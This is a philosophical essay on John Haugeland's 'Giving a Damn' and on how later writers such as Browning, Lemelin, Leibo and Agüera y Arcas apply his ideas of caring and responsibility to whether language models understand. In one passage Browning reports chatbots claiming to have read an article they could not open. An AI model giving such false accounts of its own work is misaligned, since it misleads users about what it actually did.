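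Adams and Maher do not conclude that only reflective human beings perceive. Some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones. If so, a monkey's experience might count as accurate or inaccurate because it belongs to a larger social system that can correct errors. But correction may not have to be social. People who put on prism goggles, which shift everything they see to one side, at first miss what they reach for and then adapt within minutes, without deciding to. Adams and Maher could treat seeing and reaching as another larger system that can correct errors. The ability to correct errors would then require much less than the responsibility Haugeland had in mind.

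John Kulvicki writes about pictures, which Haugeland distinguished from language by what they represent. Roth quotes Haugeland's example of the Earth in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and a property. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the silhouette could not be accurate.

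Haugeland also distinguished representing from recording, which is a replayable process that requires no intelligence. A photograph of a typed page records the words, but its content is not what the words mean. Kulvicki distinguishes pictures from language by arguing that recording provides a model for pictures, graphs and diagrams but not for language. He gives up Haugeland's aim of separating them by content alone. His proposal fits familiar cases. An instrument with a pen and a rotating drum can trace the temperature for a week, but a person has to know about the climate to write that Tuesday was cold for June.

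### "Two Dogmas of Rationalism"

Haugeland's unfinished essay *Two Dogmas of Rationalism* is mainly about propositions, which are what sentences state. In it, he sets out to expose two "tendentious yet invisible assumptions" behind rationalist thought. The first, which he calls positivism, is the claim that the world consists entirely of facts, so that true propositions would describe everything there is. The second, cognitivism, is the claim that the mind is nothing more than the rational intellect. The two go together naturally, because in a world made only of facts, a mind would need only to grasp propositions and reason from them. Haugeland was partly responding to his former colleagues in Pittsburgh, including McDowell.

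In his first argument against positivism, Haugeland says that know-how is genuine empirical knowledge and accuses positivists of denying this. For example, a biologist who has stained thousands of cells can see at a glance that a slide has gone wrong, but may be unable to tell a beginner how she knows. Without such skills, scientists would have few facts to report.

He then turns to scientific laws. Suppose someone believes that all the coins in a drawer are copper, and that copper conducts electricity. If a silver coin turns up in the drawer, she is surprised and changes her mind about the coins. But if a copper wire fails to conduct, she checks the circuit and then whether the wire is really copper, because she thinks it is impossible for copper not to conduct.

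A positivist explains this by saying that the law has a different kind of content, one that includes necessity. Haugeland replies, as Kraatz quotes him, that "propositions themselves, whatever their contents, don't do anything at all". Only people do things with propositions, and what scientists do with one depends partly on the status they give it. On his view, the necessity of a law lies in the stand scientists take on it. He draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise rather than merely describing one. Similarly, someone who says that copper must conduct commits herself to ruling out exceptions rather than reporting a further fact about copper.

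This limits where words such as "must" and "necessarily" can appear. In "I assert that p", the speaker asserts p by saying so. In "I assert that I assert that p", the second "assert" is part of what the speaker claims, so it describes an act without performing it. If "necessarily" also marks an act, it does so only when it governs a whole statement. Haugeland accepts this consequence and builds a logic of necessity and possibility that excludes embedded cases such as "it is possible that this is necessary".

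Haugeland argues that cognitivism ignores the part integrity and responsibility play in discovering the truth. He thinks logic alone would let the biologist go on blaming the stain for years, and only her existential commitment stops her. According to Kraatz, Haugeland wanted to rethink objectivity in "post-rationalist" and "post-theological" terms, which would require philosophers to rethink the theory of knowledge from the ground up.

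A cognitivist could answer that a biologist who keeps making excuses is simply being irrational, because she is ignoring evidence. Sometimes that is true, but a scientist can also know where the evidence points and be unwilling to lose ten years' work over it. Cognitivism has trouble explaining this unwillingness as irrationality, unless reason includes the willingness to act on what one knows.

### Lance's and McDowell's replies

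Lance raised his objections when Haugeland presented the paper at Georgetown University, and wrote them up at Haugeland's request. One objection is that positivism is a dogma more about knowledge than about what exists. The argument from know-how supports this objection, because even if nobody can put the biologist's skill into words, it does not follow that the cells on her slide involve anything beyond facts.

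His other objection concerns the excluded cases, which include much ordinary reasoning. Suppose the biologist thinks, "If cells must copy their DNA before dividing, then my measurement is wrong. They must copy it. So my measurement is wrong." The argument is valid only if "must" means the same thing both times. But in the "if" clause, she is not taking a stand on whether cells must copy their DNA. If "must" only ever marked a stand, it would have no function in that clause. Theories on which "wrong" expresses disapproval have the same problem with "if lying is wrong".

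Lance thinks Haugeland was mistaken to concede that his account covers only free-standing claims, and that this limit would be fatal. A fuller account would explain "if" and other logical words by what people do with them, as some philosophers have already done for "not". To deny that a cell has divided, for instance, is to rule out asserting that it has. Similarly, a speaker can use "if" to accept what would follow from a stand before taking it. The biologist first accepts that if cells must copy their DNA, that counts against her measurement. When she adds that they must, she takes the stand, and the conclusion follows.

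Lance only outlines this account, but Haugeland needs something like it for another reason. An obvious worry is that his proposal makes the laws of nature depend on scientists. Would copper still have had to conduct electricity if there had never been any physicists? That question places "had to" in a conditional, so Haugeland's restricted logic cannot express it. With Lance's extension he could answer yes, because physicists today can also hold to the law for a world without physicists.

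McDowell accepts much of what Haugeland says about science but denies that it requires abandoning rationalism. He argues for "an improved positivism, which we can see as characteristic of an improved rationalism". He rejects the assumption behind Haugeland's attack that reality and propositions are independent. He thinks we cannot explain either what the world is like or what people can think and say about it without using the idea of the other. He would also broaden the notion of reason, which could make room for the biologist's integrity. As Kraatz reports, McDowell also disputes Haugeland's description of Kant as a "hero of positivism".

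Kraatz's complaint about labels is fair where Haugeland and McDowell disagree only about the word "rationalism", but McDowell also points out that nobody can take a stand on a proposition without first understanding it. Haugeland therefore cannot explain everything about propositions by the stands people take on them. This does not refute him, since he never denied that propositions have content.

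The disagreement about necessity is real. McDowell follows Kant in thinking that judgements about what must or may be so concern "distinctive ways for things to be". If necessity is a way for things to be, people can talk about it in any part of a sentence, and the problem that Lance tries to solve never arises. But McDowell then has to explain how being necessarily so differs from just being so. Haugeland could explain the difference by describing what the physicist does when the copper wire fails to conduct.

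### The outline of Kant's argument

The appendix is a sixteen-page outline of Kant's transcendental deduction in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). In *The Pittsburgh Kantians*, Browning (2022) traces the outline to a long-running reading group of Haugeland, Conant and McDowell. Kant held that all human thought about objects relies on basic concepts, such as cause, which he called categories. The outline begins with the worry that the senses might present us with objects that the categories do not fit, which Browning calls "rogue appearances". Haugeland asks whether this is a genuine possibility and answers "No!"

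The argument starts with what it takes for experiences to belong to one person. The Scottish philosopher David Hume looked into his own mind and found no lasting self, only one experience after another. Kant replied that the self is the activity of holding these experiences together, so that a person could add "I think" to any of them. Anything a person can know must fit into this unity.

Human beings unify their experiences by ordering them in time. In Kant's example, a person who sees water freeze has to take the liquid state as coming before the solid one and both as states of the same water. Kant holds that this already involves treating the water as something that changes according to a rule. The same act therefore orders the person's experiences and represents an object governed by laws. An appearance that could not fit into this order could not be anyone's experience. Conant (2016),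 in *Why Kant Is Not a Kantian*, draws a related lesson from the deduction. He thinks Kant was attacking a "layer-cake" conception of the mind, on which the senses and the understanding can each be understood without the other.

The outline shows how much Haugeland shared with McDowell, even though they drew different conclusions from Kant. According to Browning, McDowell and Conant think that Kant's argument, properly understood, removes the problem of how thoughts can be about the world. Haugeland thinks a problem remains. Kant described a thinking subject with no history or society, and Haugeland wanted to explain how human practices, which change over time, could instead make it possible to think about the world.

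In the outline, Haugeland also writes that nature "must be law-governed, somehow or other", but Kant's argument doesn't establish what the laws are. A skin cell with half the expected DNA is not a rogue appearance, because the biologist can measure the amount, date the measurement and compare it with others. She can conclude from Kant's argument that some law covers the cell, but not whether the error lies in the stain or the theory.

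## How readers of Haugeland have applied his test to language models

None of the essay titles in *Giving a Damn* names artificial intelligence as the subject. The book came out six years before ChatGPT, and readers later extended Haugeland's remark about computers to language models. Much of that work is by Jacob Browning, one of the book's editors.

After his doctorate, Browning worked in the New York University laboratory of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who wants to know how a machine could come to understand the physical world even as well as a cat does. Browning's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 2023 magazine essay by the two, "AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms", whose title is close to Haugeland's slogan. In an interview with the American Philosophical Association, Browning complained that philosophers of AI neglect the critics of earlier decades. He named Haugeland as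 one of the underrated critics, who in his view knew enough engineering to see where the philosophical problems lay.

### What makes something a person

Browning wrote "Personhood and AI" (2023) in reply to people who had begun to call language models "who" rather than "it". According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he thinks this habit depends on a Cartesian account of personhood, which identifies persons by their cognitive sophistication and ability to solve common-sense reasoning problems. Lemelin places Browning among the critics who think language models fail to understand because they have no social life. In social life, people have obligations to each other, such as owing a friend an explanation after denting the friend's car, and being good at puzzles does not give anyone such obligations.

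Haugeland's early work has also inspired a much more welcoming view of AI persons. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) start from his 1982 account of a person as a "political and community-participating" actor. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers and can split up. For instance, a court can arrest a ship whose owners are out of reach and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue, so they suggest making the system itself answerable and letting a court seize its funds.

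Haugeland later gave up the view of norms as conformity on which the 1982 account relied. He might have objected that the ship does not take responsibility for anything, even though a court can hold it responsible. That hardly matters to a creditor, and Leibo and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of what an AI system really is. Browning has to address that question because he wants to know whether a language model understands what it says.

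### The baseball diagram and the four conditions

Haugeland's "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990) reviews theories of intentionality by assigning them positions on a baseball field. Traditional cognitive science, which looks for meaning in symbols inside the head, is at first base. Dennett, who looks for it in patterns of rational behaviour, is at second. The pragmatists, who begin with shared social practices, are at third.

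Browning's "Intentionality All-Stars Redux" opens Cappelen and Sterken's collection *Communicating with AI* (Oxford University Press, 2026). He adds a shortstop, who stands for objectivity, and turns the positions into four conditions that a speaker must meet to know what it is talking about. He takes the conditions from Kant, who asked how thoughts can be about the world at all. Browning went through them on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, in *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*.

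Formal competence is the ability to handle the logical structure of a thought. Hunters use it when they chase an animal into a forked cave, find the left branch empty and conclude that the animal went right. Someone who hears that a red box is on a blue cube uses it to keep track of which object is which colour and which is on top. Early language models were bad at this. They tended to reverse a story in which a man bit a dog, because dogs bite men much more often in the texts they had learned from. They also had trouble with negation, such as the difference between "alive" and "not alive". Noam Chomsky and his allies think this competence requires a logical engine built into the mind. Browning leaves open whether people could acquire it by learning a language.

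Rationality means using beliefs to pursue goals, and researchers test for it by changing the circumstances. Desert ants find their way home by repeating the number of steps they took on the way out. When scientists put the ants on stilts after the outward journey, the ants overshot the nest by the distance expected from their longer legs. Haugeland used the term "ersatz intentionality" for behaviour that looks intelligent until the setting changes. Browning sees a similar weakness in language models, which store what they have learned as numerical weights rather than as claims they are committed to. He therefore doubts that they can keep their beliefs consistent or revise them sensibly.

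The third condition is a grasp of an objective world, which exists independently of anyone's words and can make them false. This is close to what Haugeland meant by beholdenness. Browning looks for it in intuitive physics, the everyday knowledge that lets a child guess where a billiard ball will end up. He also cites research on a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. According to Browning, the network inferred that a square held a black piece from the pieces on other squares, instead of simply registering it. He expects this roundabout method to fail when the situation changes.

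Browning's favourite example, from a 2022 paper, is the problem of getting a couch onto a roof without using stairs or a pulley. Language models' answers included inflating the couch so that it would float up and lowering it from the bed of a truck. He thinks the wording explains both mistakes. People inflate things to make them rise, and lowering is the obvious alternative to raising, but neither fact helps get a couch onto a roof.

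The last condition is a unified self. According to the outline of Kant at the end of *Giving a Damn*, a person can know an object only by holding experiences together as their own. Browning extends this from experiences to commitments. Someone who wakes up wearing a wedding ring has a marriage to honour, and someone who made a claim yesterday has to stand by it today or take it back. As he puts it, "You can't be rational unless you're responsible." He complains that some chatbots say they have read an article when they cannot open the file.

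### How much the failures prove

Browning's evidence for the first three conditions goes out of date quickly. Language models have become much better at logic, mathematics and planning since 2022, and doing much mathematics requires keeping track of the word "not". The couch answers show how models reasoned then, but they are poor evidence about the models of 2026. A correct answer today would also be weak evidence, because newer models may have learned from texts that discuss the puzzle. A fair test would use new problems and vary them, as the scientists did with the ants.

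Researchers set up a similar test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2012, using ambiguous sentences much like the one about the raincoat. The abstract of Browning's 2023 paper with LeCun (on PhilPeople) quotes the designers' view that only a system "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass. By 2023 the designers had conceded that language models had beaten it. Browning and LeCun questioned whether the challenge had ever measured common sense. They may have been right, but when critics draw that conclusion only after a machine passes, it is unclear what any test could show. Such critics would be more convincing if they said beforehand which physical problems a model must solve.

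Browning made a bolder claim in 2022, when he and LeCun wrote in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, that a system trained on words alone would never approximate human understanding. Many models now also learn from images, so even if the prediction was correct, it does not apply to them.

Some of the evidence about negation can also be interpreted differently. Researchers had tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity by finding a pattern that marked sentences as true. The method stopped working when the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and a colleague added negations to the sentences. Browning concludes that the model has no underlying logic, but the researchers may have picked out the wrong pattern, in which case the fault lies in their method.

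### Promises and friendship

The couch and Othello board examples concern what Haugeland called common-sense and situation holism. Only Browning's fourth condition, a unified self, is recognisably a test of whether a machine gives a damn.

Browning illustrates it with a chatbot that promises to remind someone of something in a week. Many systems make no note of the promise and so cannot keep it. Browning tells the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that if a reminder does arrive, the credit belongs to the programmer who added that feature. This conclusion is too hasty, because people who use diaries to keep their promises still get the credit for keeping them. Leibo and colleagues also write about agents that remember past interactions and adapt over time, so engineers can supply at least some of the missing memory.

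But memory would not be enough to make a promise. A calendar program delivers every reminder on time without promising anything. A person who makes a promise gives someone else the right to complain if they break it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions, promises and orders always create such commitments and entitlements, and that chatbots therefore open a new kind of responsibility gap. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that never arrives, the customer has a grievance and will complain to the shop, but it is hard to believe that the chatbot has let the customer down.

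Friendship raises the same problem, which Browning discusses in "AI and the Dangers of False Friends" (2026). Many philosophers think that friends must care about each other and that this caring rests on shared feelings. Browning points out in the abstract that this seems to rule out friendship with an emotionless artificial being such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He is responding to Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, who want a less human-centred view. In "Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good" (2025), Munn and Weijers conclude that such friendships could be valuable, but worry about how such friendships might spread. Helton replies in "AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship" (2026) that a language model cannot care about anyone for that person's own sake. She thinks a relationship that imitates friendship in certain ways is bad in itself.

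Haugeland used "giving a damn" for two different things, and Data, the android in Star Trek, seems to have only one of them. He fails the 1979 test, which requires embarrassment and self-respect, and he might well miss the joke about Lucifer because he has never been tempted to make excuses for himself. But he keeps his word and risks his existence for his crew, so he seems to pass the 2006 test, which requires taking responsibility. Language models are closer to the reverse, since they can explain the joke but, Browning complains, nobody can hold them to what they say.

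### The case for saying that language models understand

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) accepts that language models work by statistics but denies that this is a reason to think they don't understand. He writes that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". If a model answers every question about a story as well as a good reader does, someone who still denies that it understands should be able to say what further observation would settle the matter. He also thinks much of intelligence is social, because it arises in dialogue and requires a sense of what other people are thinking.

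Haugeland cannot easily dismiss this challenge, because in 1979 he too judged understanding by answers to questions. A model passes that test if it chooses the German word for "bashful" in the story of the rat and explains why the friend was embarrassed. His followers therefore have to choose between the test and the requirement that anything that understands must have a self, and most of them keep the requirement.

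In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look inside language models as well as at their answers. They survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about a thing, be caused by it, share its structure as a map does, or have the function of keeping track of it. Drawing on research into the models' inner workings, they argue that the models satisfy key conditions of every theory they consider.

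This makes it hard to claim that a model's words connect only to other words. But a fuel gauge also carries information about a tank, and Haugeland wanted to know what makes a representation answerable for being wrong. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line seems to meet Adams and Maher's condition of self-correction about as well as people adapting to prism goggles do. But meeting that condition doesn't settle whether the model cares that the program was wrong.

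Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a different defence, which starts from language, in "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs", their chapter in *Communicating with AI*. Externalists hold that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. In Hilary Putnam's example, a man who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people in his community can tell them apart. A language model learned the word from the same community, so an externalist can say that its sentences are about elms too.

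Haugeland would call this derivative intentionality, since the meaning depends on experts. But the meaning of the man's words depends on them too. To treat the two cases differently, Haugeland needs to say that the man could be embarrassed by his mistake, or go and learn about trees, because he already belongs to the practice whose words he borrows. That is a reasonable answer, but it bases the difference on what the man could do rather than on what his sentence means. Philosophers are still far from agreeing on this, and the same volume includes a chapter by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye called "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless".

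### Lemelin on caring as a transformation

Lemelin gives the most direct defence of Haugeland, but first concedes almost everything that defenders of language models want. He thinks today's models satisfy the first three of Haugeland's four holisms, because they give sensible replies, cope with the raincoat sentence and keep track of a situation over a long text. He also warns against arguing that there are things computers cannot do in principle.

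Lemelin argues that existential holism is the other three holisms joined together, with each contributing a dimension of time. The rules of chess fix what makes sense in the present, common sense is inherited from the past, and a reader's sense of a situation involves looking ahead to what may happen. He contrasts this with the kind of view he calls additive, on which the models have three-quarters of what understanding requires and lack only a self. He admits that Haugeland invites such a view by presenting the holisms one after another, like a series of benchmarks.

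A mystery novel shows why he thinks these cannot be separated. When the butler washes a single glass, the reader draws on what people normally do with glasses, suspects that someone is about to find a body, and so sees the sentence differently. Heidegger called the corresponding unity in human life "care", in which people find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, deal with what is in front of them, and try to become someone.

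Lemelin takes the alternative to additive views from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who wrote about perception in humans and other animals. An additive theorist thinks that people perceive as animals do and then reason about the result. Boyle replies that reason transforms human perception, so that it shares with animal perception only "a generic structure that is realized in different ways". Lemelin argues that caring transforms reading in the same way. Engineers like to point out that birds and aeroplanes both fly, in different ways, but Lemelin denies that people and language models both read. He argues that a model has no world in which things could matter to it, so its words have nothing to be about.

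On Boyle's view, animals perceive, though differently from people. By the same reasoning, language models might understand in their own way, without caring. To deny them any understanding, Lemelin must add to Boyle's comparison the claim that things are available only to a being that cares. He bases this claim on Haugeland's view that a biologist's understanding of cells is part of her understanding of herself. That may be true of research, but people also understand many sentences about subjects in which they have no stake.

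### What could count against Lemelin

Lemelin accepts that a model's answers may be indistinguishable from a person's, so no test score could refute his claim. But his claim is an account of what understanding is, and such an account can still be refuted if it misdescribes cases that everyone already agrees on.

Young children may be one of those cases. A four-year-old who hears that the raincoat is in the bathtub because it was still wet knows that "it" means the raincoat, but it is less clear that the child has the concern for an enduring self that existential holism requires. Lemelin could say that the child cares in a simpler way, about being left out or about being big enough to do something. But if simple caring is enough for simple understanding, caring seems to come in degrees, and he has to explain why a machine could not have a little of it.

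A machine that took responsibility would challenge his view more. Browning, who is pessimistic about language models, expects that some kind of AI will eventually have a mind. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse argues that such a system would need a unified standpoint from which it could take a stand on how things are, judge that stand by norms of truth and value, and revise it in light of reasons. These criteria are close to what Haugeland asked of scientists, and Lemelin could check whether a machine meets them.

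Suppose an AI system has spent years defending a theory of cell division and then finds skin cells with half the expected DNA. It could discard the result without anyone noticing, but it checks its methods, reports the cells and finally abandons the theory. If Lemelin accepts that this system cares, his claim about machines could prove temporary, like the one Haugeland made in 1979. If he says it only behaves as though it cares, he has to explain the difference. He cannot just point out that people built it, since people also owe their consciences partly to those who raised them.

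He does have good reason to be suspicious. Language models learn from texts full of people admitting mistakes and standing by their principles, so a model could imitate the words and actions of a responsible scientist. The system's honesty would be more impressive if it reported the cells even though its training texts all supported the theory and the people who trained it had rewarded it for agreeing. Even then, someone would have to rule out a malfunction, perhaps by asking the system to defend the result and seeing whether it changed its mind for good reasons and held firm against bad ones.
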